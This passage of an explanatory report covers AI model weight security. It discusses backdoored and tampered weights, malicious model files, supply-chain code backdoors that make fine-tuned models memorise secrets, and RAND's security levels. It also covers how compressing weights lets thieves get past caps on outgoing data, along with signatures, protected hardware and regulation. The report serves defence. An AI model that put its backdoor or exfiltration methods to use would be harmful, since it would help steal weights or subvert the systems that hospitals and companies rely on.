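The main tests used news, reviews and general questions, not medical records, and recovery worsened as texts grew longer. A doctor's note is usually much longer than 16 tokens. The tampering also makes the model useless for its real task, though participants might not notice in time because the attack needs only one round of training. For hospitals, the threat would come from the organisation running the server or someone who had broken into it.

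### Public repositories and file formats

An attacker who alters a model still has to get somebody to use it. Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face, and the attacker might imitate a known publisher, as Mithril did, or take over the publisher's account. Han and colleagues point out that people often download a model, fine-tune it and upload the result for others. The fault in a tampered model could therefore spread through developers who had done nothing wrong.

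Some model files can run harmful code on the computer that opens them. Files in pickle, a format that many models still use, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads them. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026), an article from a company that sells security monitoring for graphics chips, cites researchers who found files on Hugging Face that gave an outsider remote control of the user's machine. Loading weights from safetensors, a newer format, doesn't run code from the file. But safetensors doesn't protect against harmful weights, and a backdoored model works equally well in either format.

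Many models also come with code that defines their architecture. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack hidden in that code. When a company fine-tunes the model on its own computers, the code makes the model memorise secrets such as access keys and social security numbers. The attacker later extracts them with black-box access. The attack is a research demonstration, but criminals do target the software around models. Stojaczyk and Tinoco report that in April 2026 two versions of Lightning, a package for training models, began stealing passwords and keys as soon as a program loaded the package. That incident didn't involve changing a model's weights.

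Attackers could also target the repository itself. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. The company verified that its published software packages were clean, but for public models it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. That assurance is slightly weaker, and the company gave it within days, while it was still assessing the effect on customers' data. Even so, the intruder apparently did not use the stolen credentials to alter public models.

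There is no widely known case of secretly altered weights harming a patient or a company. Such a case would be hard to recognise, but criminals also have little reason to alter weights. A subtle edit helps them only if a suitable target asks a question that triggers it, whereas a malicious pickle file can steal passwords as soon as someone opens it.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so a hospital can check that its copy of a model is identical to the developer's. The hospital needs to get the correct hash from a trusted source, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it. A digital signature helps by proving that someone with the developer's secret key approved that exact file.

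Neither a hash nor a signature proves that the model is safe. If the attacker changed the weights before the developer signed the file, or if the developer is the attacker, the signature is still valid. A hash also can't distinguish a harmful change from a useful one. Lowering the screening model's first weight to 1 changes the hash, but so does legitimate fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes a model has to calculate a new hash for its own version. It can use that hash to detect later changes, but not a backdoor that was already there.

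Han and colleagues suggest keeping a permanent record of every change to a medical model and requiring it to pass medical tests before each update. The record would help investigators find out when a fault appeared. The tests would catch a false fact only if they covered it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such measures still need validation in large-scale use.

Checking a file also cannot detect changes made after a computer loads it. Stojaczyk and Tinoco demonstrated this by using a malicious software library to change a small model's weights in the graphics chip's memory. The model then gave a different answer to the same question, although the file on disk, and therefore its hash, had not changed.

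## Protecting weights, and systems whose weights are known

An organisation can keep its weights secret, or it can build a system that stays safe even if attackers have them. A hospital that uses an open-weight model has to rely mostly on the second approach. A developer of closed models needs both, because secrecy sometimes fails.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each one should stop. The resources in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

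| Level | Attacker | Resources | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Encrypted weights; a log of who opens them |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; tests by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
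| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on all outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Storage on a network with no outside connection |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer has to protect the weights even if all the others have failed, and the whole system fails if testers break any one layer. The extra layers guard against flaws that only the attacker knows about.

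RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The higher levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Developers would keep weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, and move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well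 enough without government help.

Developers disclose little about which security level they have reached. Anthropic gave one of the fuller accounts in May 2025, describing more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That is close to SL3, except that Anthropic's policy at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders. In a longer report, Anthropic said its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels as targets for models with dangerous abilities, but these targets don't show which level the company has reached.

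Lisa Thiergart, first author of the SL5 draft, estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Thiergart works with security staff from several developers but stressed that the estimate was personal. If it is right, the best-resourced states could probably steal most leading models.

### Compartments for know-how

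In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published five matching security levels for algorithmic insight, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five attackers. A company can choose different levels for its weights and its algorithmic insight.

Six of the 44 routes by which insight can leak are additions to RAND's framework: former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside the workplace, surveillance from inside it, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak information. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit several of the 44 routes, including former employees and exposed passwords, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

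The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Suppose a new training method combines a way of cleaning data, an unusual layer and a schedule for adjusting the weights. If each team knows only one part, a spy who recruits one researcher learns only that part.

At ISL2, the company informally limits information to the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, with lists of authorised people and separate confidentiality agreements. At ISL4, encryption and the computers' operating systems keep the compartments apart. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the company buys equipment for each through a separate supplier.

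Compartmentalizing research slows it because new ideas often come from combining old ones. Experts agreed that the strictest measures would be costly but disagreed on whether the secrets justify the cost. Most of those from intelligence considered soundproof and radio-shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. ISL4 would make little sense for an insight that rivals will discover within weeks.

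### Limits on access

Limiting how many people have access to the weights leaves attackers fewer people to bribe or deceive. For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own programs on the weights with limited output, at most 50 access the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Some of its experts wanted a limit of a few dozen people or fewer, but others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

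Most staff can work without access to the weights file. A researcher can prompt a model, or fine-tune it, through software that never displays its weights. The software has to be very restrictive, though. Even if a program returns only one weight at a time, anyone who can run it billions of times can copy the model.

RAND also suggests leaving a fake weight file on a poorly protected server, so that an intruder who opens it sets off an alarm. Many experts think such traps don't work.

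### Caps on outgoing data

Weight files are unusually large for secrets, and *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Greenblatt, argues that developers should exploit this by limiting how much data their servers can send out. If a 1-terabyte model sits on servers that can send out only 1 gigabyte a day, an intruder needs 1,000 days to copy it out. That gives the owner almost three years to notice, and the model may be obsolete by then.

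This reasoning assumes that the thief needs the whole file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a thief can compress the weights much further than a company that has to run the model efficiently. The thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later by fine-tuning. They calculate the chance of escaping detection as

(1 − p)ᵀ

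where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days the theft takes. The table applies this to the 1-terabyte model, assuming 16 bits per weight and a 1% daily chance of detection.

| What the thief sends | Size | Days | Chance of escaping detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 1,000 GB | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 250 GB | 250 | 8% |
| A copy compressed 16 times | 62.5 GB | 62.5 | 53% |
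| A copy compressed 100 times | 10 GB | 10 | 90% |

There is good evidence that models still work with their weights rounded to 4 bits, since companies routinely run such models. The evidence for greater compression is weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, and after repair it lost only 1.6% on a knowledge test. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed to 1.52 bits per weight and repaired with much less data, scored 48.5%, compared with about 70% for the original and 25% for guessing. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on a test of a repaired model.

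A cap also has to apply to all users combined. RAND suggests that perhaps 50 approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take out a terabyte of weights in 20 months, or a 4-bit version in five. Another of RAND's examples is much stricter, with a total limit of 1% of the model's size per year. RAND advises owners to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. Part of a model may also be enough for an attacker, because many large models consist of partly separate "experts".

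Public services have to send out a lot of data. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A daily cap of 1 gigabyte would serve some 33,000 people, but a service with 10 million users would send about 300 gigabytes a day. An intruder who could hide weights in 1% of that traffic would need 333 days to send out the full file, or about 21 days for a copy compressed to a sixteenth of its size.

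Defenders can use compression too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that text generally compresses better than weights, so compressing a service's answers allows a stricter cap on outgoing data. It also proposes having a weaker model write the full answer for the user by putting questions to the most capable model, which sends back only a few bits at a time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) combines caps with checks that make it harder to hide data in the model's outputs. It recommends that the server send messages only in response to requests.

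Caps on outbound network traffic don't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the encrypted drives in the SL5 draft would need guarding. Caps don't stop distillation, because the copier collects the model's ordinary answers. They also don't protect know-how that fits in a paragraph, or small models. Someone could copy out a 32-megabyte chest X-ray model 31 times a day under a 1-gigabyte daily cap. A hospital that has trained small additions to a public language model may have a similarly small file to keep secret.

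RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps on outbound data. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and harm legitimate users. Both views can be right, because a research server with 50 users needs to send far less data than a chatbot with millions. Anthropic has introduced caps but called them preliminary.

Brown and colleagues also recommend putting a hidden mark in each copy of the weights. The mark could help investigators work out which copy a thief had taken, though it wouldn't stop the theft.

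### Protected hardware

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect weights while a chip is using them. Confidential computing keeps the unencrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware, which runs only programs that the owner has approved. Someone who takes over the rest of the computer then sees only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a valuable next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with AI chips.

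The hardware available in early 2026 still had security gaps. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial manufacturers did not promise protection against physical attack. Such protection matters most for devices that an attacker can buy or capture. An attacker might also extract data by combining several approved operations, none of which could extract it alone. A developer can't fix such gaps quickly, because new chip security features take years to design.

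Locks built into the model are weaker. *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) describes a lock in which the developer trains a network to work properly only when its software adds a secret pattern of numbers to the calculations. The method needs few resources, but an attacker who gets the weights and a small amount of labelled data can remove the lock by fine-tuning. Yan does not claim that it protects weights the way encryption does.

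### Systems that stay safe when the weights are known

A hospital that assumes its attacker has the weights can put safeguards around the model. The most reliable checks on inputs don't depend on another neural network. Suppose an attacker tries to avoid a flag by changing the example patient's measurements from (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6, 0.2). If the laboratory has also sent its results directly to the patient's record, a simple program can compare the two and find the mismatch. Knowing the weights doesn't help the attacker get past this check, though access to both systems would.

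RAND recommends a separate component, perhaps another AI model, to detect adversarial inputs, but rates such measures as less reliable than ordinary security. If the attacker knows the detector's weights too, they can search for an input that fools both models.

Human review can catch what a model misses, but not if reviewers see only the cases that the model flags. An insurer or hospital could also review a random 5% of results. It would then have a 64% chance of reviewing at least one of 20 fraudulent claims, but only a 5% chance of reviewing a single altered scan. Random checks are therefore better at deterring repeated fraud than at protecting a particular patient.

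Limited permissions reduce the damage when other checks fail. A model that summarises doctors' letters doesn't need permission to change prescriptions, and an insurer can let a model approve small claims while a person decides on large ones. Software that the model can't alter has to enforce these limits.

A realistic test gives the testers everything an attacker might have. For SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team and giving it plenty of money, the system's design and code, and employees' passwords. For a system built on known weights, the testers also need the weights and a description of every defence. Several defences against altered images and face reconstruction looked effective until researchers designed attacks specifically for them. The owner can let testers calculate gradients on the owner's computers, so the test doesn't create another copy of the weights that could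 be stolen.

Adversarial training can make the model harder to fool, and differential privacy can limit what its weights reveal. Neither stops a criminal from misusing a private copy, and no defence against retraining has proved reliable. Safeguards around a hospital's system protect the hospital and its patients, but can't control what other people do with the same weights.

### The dispute over openness

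Supporters of open models often cite open-source software, whose code anyone can read. They argue that with enough independent readers, somebody will find each bug, and that users needn't take the developer's word that a program is safe. Closed software has bugs too, but fewer people can look for them.

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a description of it, as long as the key stays secret. Later engineers extended this principle to systems in general, arguing that their security should not depend on keeping the design secret. On this view, a hospital's AI system is badly designed if its safety depends on keeping the weights secret.

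The principle supports the safeguards above, but it doesn't show that publishing weights is harmless, because an open-weight model has no secret that serves as a key. A closed developer in effect treats its weights as the key. A cipher's owner can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing stolen weights may mean training a new model at a cost of millions of dollars.

In October 2026, Zingg and three colleagues at ETH Zurich argued that the comparison with open-source software fails even for fully transparent models, whose developers publish the weights, training data and training code. Someone who doubts an open-source program can often rebuild it from its code and check that the result matches the published version bit for bit. Users of a model can't do this, because few could afford to retrain a large model and the retrained weights would differ anyway. Training spreads its sums over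 many chips, and computers round numbers as they add, so adding in a different order gives a slightly different total, and these differences build up over many steps.

Users therefore can't confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights. They also can't rule out a backdoor by reading the data, because there is too much to read and a few poisoned documents can create one. Even someone who found these documents might not be able to prove that the developer put them there.

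Flaws in a model are also hard to repair. A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines, but fine-tuning a model may only hide the fault. Zingg and colleagues argue that a reliable fix would probably require retraining from scratch. A software update protects the person who installs it, but a criminal who uses a model to plan an attack has no reason to install a safer version, and the victim may never have used the model.

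A developer could prove how it trained a model by training it inside protected hardware that signs a record of the code, data and resulting weights, but users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. So far researchers have shown this to be practical only for small models and fine-tuning. Another method lets an outsider check the training itself. It has worked on models with about 1 billion weights, but the outsider needs a lot of computing power.

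The reply is strong against the claim that openness alone makes a model trustworthy. It is much weaker as an argument for closed models, whose users have to trust the developer even more. Zingg and colleagues accept this, and recommend no single degree of openness. They concede several benefits:

- Users can be sure that the model they tested is the one they are running. A closed service can change without notice.
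- Published data lets outsiders check whether a developer trained a model on the questions in a test.
- Programmers can review the training code as they would any other software.
- Much of what researchers know about weaknesses in language models came from studying open weights, and it has helped to protect closed models too.
- Competing companies can host the same model, which tends to lower prices.

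Nobody can withdraw a model from a user who has a copy and the computers to run it. Zingg and colleagues note that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so a foreign company's access to a closed model can end suddenly. A company that has a copy of a model but can't train its own still depends on others for newer ones.

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patients' records inside the building, continue working when its internet connection fails, and keep using the exact version it has tested. A bank gains similar control over customers' data. Uber and Notion lost data through Fireworks, even though the models were open, because they sent the data to an outside host. But the hospital has to secure its own servers and install its own software fixes, and a small hospital may do this worse than a specialist supplier. Running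 a public model locally makes most sense where the data is sensitive, the staff are capable, and a doctor checks the results.

### What the rules require

Few rules on AI security deal directly with weights, and those that do are mostly general.

| Rules | Legal force | Keeping weights secret | Attacks on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Binding security law for connected devices; advisory guidance on AI | Draft guidance lists model theft as a risk | Draft guidance lists poisoned data and misleading inputs |
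| US defence law of December 2025 | Orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for suppliers | Framework must address theft | Framework must address tampering |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025 | "Adequate" cybersecurity | Developers must test for adversarial weaknesses |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties phased in later | Protection against attacks on confidentiality, where appropriate | Protection against poisoned data and adversarial examples, where appropriate |
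| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights | No specific technical standard |

Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of connected medical devices to give the FDA a list of the software inside and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 applied the same approach to AI. FDA guidance is advisory even when final, but a manufacturer that ignores it can expect harder questions when it seeks approval. The FDA can also approve some planned updates to a model in advance, which makes retraining easier if the model proves vulnerable.

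The US defence law for the 2026 financial year requires the Pentagon to set security requirements for AI suppliers, covering insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft. These requirements bind suppliers only once they are written into contracts. A separate certification scheme, CMMC, began to appear in contracts in November 2025. It protects sensitive government information, so it doesn't automatically cover a commercial model's weights.

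The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to protect the weights of their most capable models against insiders and non-state outside attackers. The promise ends once a developer publishes the weights, and it doesn't cover a model less capable than one that anyone can download, since stealing it would gain a thief little. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

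The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are closer to what a hospital needs, because they cover misleading inputs as well as theft. They were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. It also exempts many open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, which Zingg and colleagues warn could reduce scrutiny.

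California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their security and follow their own published plans, but lets them choose how strong that security is. They must report the theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury, so a spy could copy a model without the developer having to report it.

None of these rules requires a developer to reach a particular RAND level. In a study of possible regimes, RAND describes three ways to put more pressure on developers: standards that the government enforces, approval for companies that want to sell AI to federal agencies, and certification by an industry group. Under a fourth option, companies would regulate themselves, but the government would share intelligence and expertise with them.
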